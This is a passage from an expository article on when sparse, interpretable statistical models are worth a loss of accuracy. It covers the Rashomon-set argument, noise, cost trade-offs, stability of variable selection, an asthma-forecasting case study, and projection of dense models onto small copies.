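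However, the comparison does not separate the effects of sparseness and shrinkage. The researchers trained the sparse layer with an elastic net penalty and the dense layer with no penalty. A dense layer with a ridge penalty might have done as well as the sparse layer or better. The differences on CIFAR-100 are also small, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

The models were still less accurate than networks without a concept bottleneck. In tests that started from a stronger image network, the concept model reached 85.6% on CIFAR-100 and 88.0% on birds, while the best unrestricted method reached 92.8% and 91.1%. The sparse layer is probably not the main reason for this gap, since removing the penalty in the other tests raised accuracy by at most half a percentage point. More of the gap may come from forcing every prediction through named concepts, or from other differences between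 the methods.

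## When sparseness is worth a loss of accuracy

Before giving up accuracy for sparseness, an analyst should check whether some sparse model predicts as well as the best dense one. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that on most noisy datasets one does.

### The argument that simple models exist

Breiman described an "Occam dilemma", in which people must choose between simple models and accurate ones, in the same 2001 paper that named the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that the Rashomon effect undermines the dilemma, because if a great many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple.

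Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate this with finite sets of models. Suppose 1% of 100,000 complex models are close to the best. If the simple models are a random 526 of these, the chance that at least one of them is close to the best is more than 99%.

In practice, simple models, such as decision trees with five leaves, are not a random sample of complex ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore prove a second result under two more realistic conditions. A small change in a model's predictions must cause only a small change in its error, and for every good complex model, some simple model must make nearly the same predictions. Under these conditions, a larger Rashomon set contains more simple models.

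The second condition matters most, and a large Rashomon set does not guarantee that it holds. In the earlier example of a dense truth, 100 uncorrelated inputs each have a weight of 0.1. Changing these weights slightly gives infinitely many other good models. But if the noise has variance 1, a model with only five inputs captures just 5% of the signal and has a squared error of 1.95, compared with 1 for the true model.

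Analysts can rarely check directly whether the Rashomon set is large. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running several very different algorithms on the data. If the algorithms all perform about equally well, the set is probably large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many Rashomon sets are large because of noise. By noise they mean randomness in the outcome that the inputs cannot predict, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job. Noise makes overfitting worse, so an analyst who tests models on held-out cases will notice and switch to a simpler kind of model. Among simpler models, a larger share are close to the best, which the researchers confirmed on 19 datasets. They also found that cross-validation chose shallower decision trees as they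 added noise to the outcomes.

Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculated the size of the effect for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose noise flips each outcome with probability $\rho$, whatever the inputs are. A model that would be wrong in a share $L$ of cases without the noise is now wrong in

$$L(1-\rho) + (1-L)\rho = \rho + (1-2\rho)L$$

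Noise therefore multiplies the gap in error rate between any two models by $1-2\rho$. If a simple model is wrong in 12% of cases without noise and a complex one in 10%, flipping 20% of the outcomes ($\rho = 0.2$) raises these rates to 27.2% and 26%, so the gap falls from 2 percentage points to 1.2.

If the analyst also adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of complexity $R$, such as each leaf of a tree, then the best model for the noisy data is the one that minimises

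$$L + \frac{\lambda}{1-2\rho}R$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra leaf must improve accuracy by 1 percentage point for the best tree to include it. If 20% of the outcomes are flipped, the leaf must improve accuracy on the clean outcomes by 1.67 points, so the best tree will usually be smaller. Boner and colleagues report that trees with four to ten leaves matched the accuracy of black-box models on eight datasets about reoffending and credit default.

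The formula also shows that this kind of noise does not change which model is best if $\lambda$ is zero and the data are unlimited. The noise favours simple models only when data are scarce or the analyst already penalises complexity through $\lambda$.

Even a small gap in accuracy may matter. For a lender with a million applicants, a gap of 1.2 percentage points is 12,000 decisions. A gap can also look small only because the outcome is noisy. In the example with 100 inputs, raising the variance of the noise from 1 to 100 brings the five-input model's squared error within 1% of the lowest possible, although the model still captures only 5% of the predictable variance.

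### How far the claim holds

Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. Image recognition has little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and large neural networks do far better at it than simple models.

Rudin also defines "simple" more broadly than Breiman seems to have, to include any model that fits on a sheet of paper. This covers optimised decision trees and generalised additive models, which fit a curve for each input and add up the results. Such a curve can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then levelling off, which a linear model such as the lasso cannot do. The claim therefore does not mean that the lasso will match a black box.

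Some support comes from industry. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman in 2001 that models with 27 to 36 inputs performed equally well on test data. An additive scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. In medicine, Ustun and colleagues note that experts chose the points in the CHADS₂ stroke score by judgement, and that a later attempt to improve it performed worse. They cite a model as easy to interpret as CHADS₂ but far more accurate, because its designers optimised it for both. Some of the accuracy loss that people blame on simplicity may come from poor design.

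Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and collaborators, and other comparisons are less favourable. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a 0-to-1 score that averages performance over the classes. Logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset, close to the 0.716 of XGBoost, a popular black-box method. On another it scored 0.476 against XGBoost's 0.942, although a decision tree reached 0.844. The better of logistic regression and a tree was within about 0.04 of XGBoost on five datasets, and behind by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. These figures reflect a model's form more than its size, because ordinary logistic regression keeps every input.

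*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also found a loss of accuracy. A black box ranked a positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time and an additive model did so 90.0% of the time, so the additive model made about a fifth more mistakes. The study then turned explanations of the black box into predictors and found that these lost little accuracy. On such data, an analyst could keep the black box and explain it afterwards. But the explanations are still approximations, and they get worse when inputs depend on each other.

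*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the outcome was a number, a kind of additive model and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, generally did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently ahead. The study did not include black boxes, so it shows which simple models to try but not how much accuracy they lose.

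Rudin's argument justifies looking for a simple model, but not assuming that one exists. Economic data are noisy, for example, yet small models usually predicted less well in the study by Giannone and colleagues.

### Comparing the costs

If a sparse model is less accurate, the analyst can weigh that loss against the money the model saves. Suppose a sparse model with five inputs is wrong in 11% of cases and a dense one with 40 inputs is wrong in 10%. If an error costs $500, the sparse model's extra errors cost $0.01 \times \$500 = \$5$ per case. If each input costs $0.50 to collect, using 35 fewer inputs saves $17.50 per case. The table shows the total cost per case at three prices.

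| Price of each input | Sparse model | Dense model | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $55.00 + $2.50 = $57.50 | $50.00 + $20.00 = $70.00 | Sparse, by $12.50 |
| $0.10 | $55.00 + $0.50 = $55.50 | $50.00 + $4.00 = $54.00 | Dense, by $1.50 |
| Free | $55.00 | $50.00 | Dense, by $5.00 |

The two models cost the same when an input costs about $0.14. In general, the sparse model is worth using if

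$$c_{\text{error}}\,(e_s - e_d) < c_{\text{input}}\,(k_d - k_s) + B$$

where $e_s$ and $e_d$ are the error rates of the sparse and dense models, $k_s$ and $k_d$ are their numbers of inputs, and $B$ is the value per case of any other benefit of sparseness.

If the inputs are free, $B$ has to be more than $5. Human checking could provide this if checking the sparse model prevented over one more error per 100 cases than checking the dense one. This count must subtract the errors people introduce by overruling correct predictions. If checkers change three decisions in 100 and are right about two, they prevent one error on balance.

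An analyst should test whether seeing a sparse model's weights helps people correct its mistakes. In apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a model's weights were often worse at correcting a serious mistake by the model than people who couldn't.

The method that Ustun and colleagues developed can make this comparison while it chooses the inputs. Apart from a tiny extra term that breaks ties, it minimises

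$$\text{error rate} + C_0 \times \text{number of inputs}$$

so an input stays only if it lowers the error rate by more than $C_0$. In the example, $C_0$ should be $0.50 divided by $500, or 0.001, which means that each input has to lower the error rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. The 35 extra inputs lower it by only one point in total, an average of 0.03 points each. But one of them might be much more useful than the rest. If adding it to the sparse model cut the error rate from 11% to 10.7%, it would save $1.50 per case and cost $0.50. A model with six inputs would then be better than either of the original two.

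The error rates are also uncertain. Suppose the analyst tested both models on 1,000 cases, and exactly one of them was right in 5% of those cases. The measured gap of one percentage point then has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4 points. The extra errors could therefore cost between −$2 and $12 per case. Even $12 is less than the $17.50 saved on measurement when inputs cost $0.50, so the sparse model is a safe choice at that price. If inputs are free, 1,000 cases are too few to show which model is better.

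### What different goals allow

What an analyst can afford to lose depends on what the model is for.

| Goal | Can accuracy fall? | Can the list of inputs change at each refit? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap measurement | Yes, if the savings are worth more | Yes |
| Use or challenge by people | Yes, if people gain enough | Only if few individual decisions change |
| Finding causes | Yes | No |
| Estimating one causal effect | Yes, for predictions of the outcome | Only if the estimate hardly changes |
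| Forecasting alone | No | Yes |

If two blood proteins carry the same information, a hospital that wants to keep measurement cheap can measure either one, and it does not matter if a refit would have chosen the other. Stability matters more once the hospital has bought equipment for a particular test. It can then keep the list of proteins fixed and periodically check the test's accuracy on new patients.

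Sparseness can be worth a loss of accuracy when people need to use a model by hand or challenge its decisions. A doctor without a computer may reasonably prefer a slightly less accurate score that is easy to add up. A loan applicant who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what the lender's model used, and the lender can list this completely if the model is short. However, if an equally accurate model would have accepted the applicant, the stated reason explains the refusal but does not show that it was necessary. A lender should therefore refit the model on resampled data and count how many applicants would get a different decision.

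People can also use a simple model to find faults in the data. Rudin's team tried to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes from repair tickets and cable records, some of which dated from the 1880s. Complex methods were no more accurate than logistic regression. Power engineers could understand the logistic models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. Rudin says this made the final predictions more accurate. This is a single case without a comparison group. The benefit also came during development, so another team could use a simple model to clean the data and then fit a dense one.

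Accuracy matters less when the goal is to find causes, because the best predictors need not be causes. Selection stability is essential, because a biologist cannot use a list that changes with the sample to decide which genes to study. Stability does not show that a variable is a cause, however. Nicotine-stained fingers might appear in every model of lung cancer, but removing the stains would not prevent the disease.

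A short gene list can work well as a test but fail as a biological explanation. A test needs only genes whose activity correlates with the disease, and a laboratory can check it on new patients. An explanation also implies that the listed genes do something that the omitted ones do not. Bratsberg and colleagues cite an analysis that found, in a single breast cancer dataset, several different sets of 70 genes that predicted survival equally well. Any of these sets might make a good test, but they cannot all be the set of genes that drives the disease. We would expect several sets to predict equally well if a few hidden biological processes affect many genes at once.

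Even when just a few genes matter, the lasso can be relied on to find them only if the irrelevant genes do not depend too strongly on the relevant ones. Bratsberg and colleagues cite a study of three types of molecular data and three cancers in which this condition often failed. They also note that genes with a direct role in a disease may account for only a small part of the risk, so a method that selects strong predictors could miss them.

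Selecting groups of genes may be more useful. Bektaş and Gönen describe a model of tumour size that chooses among biological pathways, which are sets of genes that work together. It was at least as accurate as methods such as random forests and used far fewer inputs. But a selected pathway may also be only a marker of the disease, so researchers still need experiments that change its activity.

**Estimating one causal effect.** The aim is to estimate the effect rather than predict the outcome, and a model that predicts well can still bias the estimate by leaving out necessary controls. The list of controls may change between refits as long as the estimated effect hardly changes.

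Rudin prefers to compare each person with others who are almost identical except for the treatment, because anyone can inspect the matched groups. But close matches become rare as the number of characteristics grows. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics have more than a million combinations, so the analyst has to decide which characteristics matter most, and therefore still has to ask whether a few controls are enough.

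Sparseness is not worth a loss of accuracy if a model is used only for forecasting, its inputs are cheap, and nobody needs to understand how it works. The model can use different inputs after every refit, as long as its predictions stay accurate.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against size

*Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (Colen, Werner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sparse model with a simpler model and a dense one. The models predicted how many children from each of 42 zip codes in coastal Virginia would visit a children's hospital or its partner clinics for asthma each day. The inputs were five air pollutants, three weather measurements, an index of neighbourhood conditions, the number of positive COVID-19 tests in the state, and the day of the week and month.

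The simplest model gave each input one weight. For the sparse models, the researchers started with a library of 83 terms that included squares and products of the inputs. They fitted all the terms, removed those with weights below a threshold and repeated the process. The dense model was a neural network. The table gives each model's accuracy on zip codes not used for fitting.

| Model | Size | Variance explained | Average error (visits per day) |
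|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per input | 28 weights | 27.0% | 2.94 |
| Sparse | About 45 of 83 terms | 39.9% | 2.64 |
| Neural network | About 73,000 weights | 64.5% | 2.04 |

The researchers tried 25 thresholds and plotted accuracy against the number of terms. Models with fewer than ten terms were less accurate than the simplest model. Accuracy then rose with the number of terms up to about 40, after which extra terms helped little. They chose a model near that point.

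The bend shows how many terms from this library are worth including, but even the best terms in it may not make the model accurate enough. At the bend, the sparse model explained about 25 percentage points less of the variance than the neural network, and had closed only about a third of the gap between the simplest model and the network. The curve had nearly levelled off, so adding the remaining terms could not close much more of the gap. A larger library, with cubes or products of three inputs, might help. The bend is also not evidence that asthma attacks have 40 causes.

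The horizontal axis counts terms rather than inputs. For example, temperature, its square and its product with nitrogen dioxide are three terms but require only two measurements. The sparse model probably saved few measurements, if any, because its terms still involved the same pollutants and weather readings. An analyst who wants to save money should plot the curve against the cost of the inputs instead.

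The measured advantage also depends on which cases were held out. Colen and colleagues tested the models on new zip codes but not on new days. The number of COVID-19 cases was the same for every zip code on a given day, and the weather was probably similar. The neural network could have used these values to identify days on which many children elsewhere had been ill. This would improve its score without helping it forecast next year's visits, so its true advantage may be smaller than measured. A hospital that wants forecasts should test the models on later dates.

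The three models also differed in their estimates of the risks. The table shows the factor by which expected visits changed when an input rose by its interquartile range, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Input | One weight per input | Sparse | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.49 |
| Neighbourhood opportunity | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
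| Temperature | 1.23 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

All three models associated nitrogen dioxide with more visits, and better neighbourhood conditions with fewer visits. In two of them, sulphur dioxide appeared to protect children, although earlier studies had found it harmful. This effect almost disappeared in the sparse model. The researchers suggest that the sparse model attributed it to combinations of inputs instead, but they do not know why it reappeared in the neural network. The sparse model's result is more plausible but may still be wrong, and none of these models can show that a pollutant causes asthma attacks.

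The choice is simpler when the forecasts are used to plan staffing. If the network kept its advantage on later dates, its forecasts would be closer than the sparse model's by about 0.6 visits per day, and a typical day has six visits. The hospital would have little reason to use the sparse model, because both models need much the same data.

### Copying a dense model

Riha and colleagues recommend a projection method in which the analyst first fits the best dense model, then finds the smallest model that reproduces the dense model's predictions within a stated tolerance.

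For a linear model, let $\hat{y}_i$ be the dense model's prediction for case $i$. For each set of inputs $S$, the analyst finds the weights $b_j$ that minimise

$$D(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\hat{y}_i - \sum_{j \in S} x_{ij}b_j\Big)^2$$

and looks for the smallest set whose $D(S)$ is within the tolerance, such as 5% of the variance of the dense predictions. Ordinary selection would fit the small model to the outcomes. The dense model's predictions contain less noise than the outcomes do, so an input is less likely to be selected because it happens to match the noise.

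In the earlier example with two overlapping inputs, ridge regression gave weights of 1.175 and 0.775 in sample A. A model with only $x_1$ leaves 1.6% of the variance of these predictions unexplained, and one with only $x_2$ leaves 3.6%. In sample B the figures are reversed, so an analyst who reports only the closest single-input model will still name a different input in each sample. But with a tolerance of 5%, both single-input models pass in both samples, so an analyst who lists every model that passes will report the same models in both.

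For yes-or-no predictions, the costs can determine how much disagreement to tolerate between a dense model and a small copy. If the dense model is wrong in 10% of cases and the copy disagrees with it in 3%, the copy is wrong in at most 13%. In the example with 40 inputs, the $17.50 saved on measurement is worth 3.5 percentage points of error. A five-input copy that disagrees with the dense model in less than 3.5% of cases is therefore sure to be cheaper overall on the cases where disagreement was measured, even if the copy is wrong every time they disagree.

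The method has several limits:

- The copy inherits the dense model's mistakes, so an analyst must first test the dense model on held-out cases.
- No small model may be close enough. Colen and colleagues used their neural network as a benchmark but fitted the sparse models to the actual visits. If they had tried to copy the network with the same 83 terms, they would probably have missed any strict tolerance.
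- An average can hide large differences for some people. A copy that disagrees with the dense model in 3% of all cases could disagree in 30% of cases in a group that makes up a tenth of the population.
- There may be too many sets of inputs to check. Analysts usually add one input at a time, which can miss a smaller set that works equally well.
- The copy fully explains a decision only if it makes the decision. If a bank decides with the dense model and shows customers the copy, the explanation will be wrong whenever the two disagree.

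### The price of interpretability

A curve of accuracy against size treats all models with the same number of inputs as equally easy to explain. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general curve, called the price of interpretability, which plots a score for how hard a model is to explain against the model's error. A model is on the curve if no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in the other.

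Their score depends on how someone would explain the model step by step, changing one weight at a time. In their example, a model predicts a child's age from height and weight, all on a common scale:

$$\text{age} = 2.12 \times \text{height} - 0.94 \times \text{weight}$$

The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. The model's mean squared error is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a model with no inputs. The table shows three two-step explanations. The first two lead to this model, and the third leads to a slightly different one.

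| Explanation | Error after one step | Error after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce height, then weight | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Introduce weight, then height | 4.74 | 0.25 |
| Make the best possible change at each step | 0.42 | 0.39 |

The first step of the second explanation suggests that heavier children are younger, and it predicts worse than a model with no inputs. The third explanation starts with the best model that uses height alone, so it is useful immediately, but its final model is less accurate.

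If $c_k$ is the error after step $k$, the score for an explanation with $K$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c_k$$

and a lower score means that the explanation is easier. A model's own score is that of its easiest explanation. The analyst chooses $\gamma$. A small value favours explanations that are accurate from the first step. A very large value favours those with the fewest steps, which is the same as favouring models with the fewest inputs. Ordinary sparseness is therefore a special case. In the example, the third explanation scores better than the first when $\gamma$ is below about 5, and worse when it is higher.

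With ordinary sparseness, the loss of accuracy is easy to see. Dropping weight from the model raises the error from 0.25 to 0.42. With other values of $\gamma$, the loss depends on an assumption about what makes an explanation easy, and the researchers did not test their score on people. They acknowledge that practitioners sometimes prefer a deeper decision tree because they can justify it more convincingly. They also point out that European law gives people a right to an explanation, "not a right to be affected only by sparse models". A lender could therefore keep a dense model and explain it in steps, if applicants can follow them.
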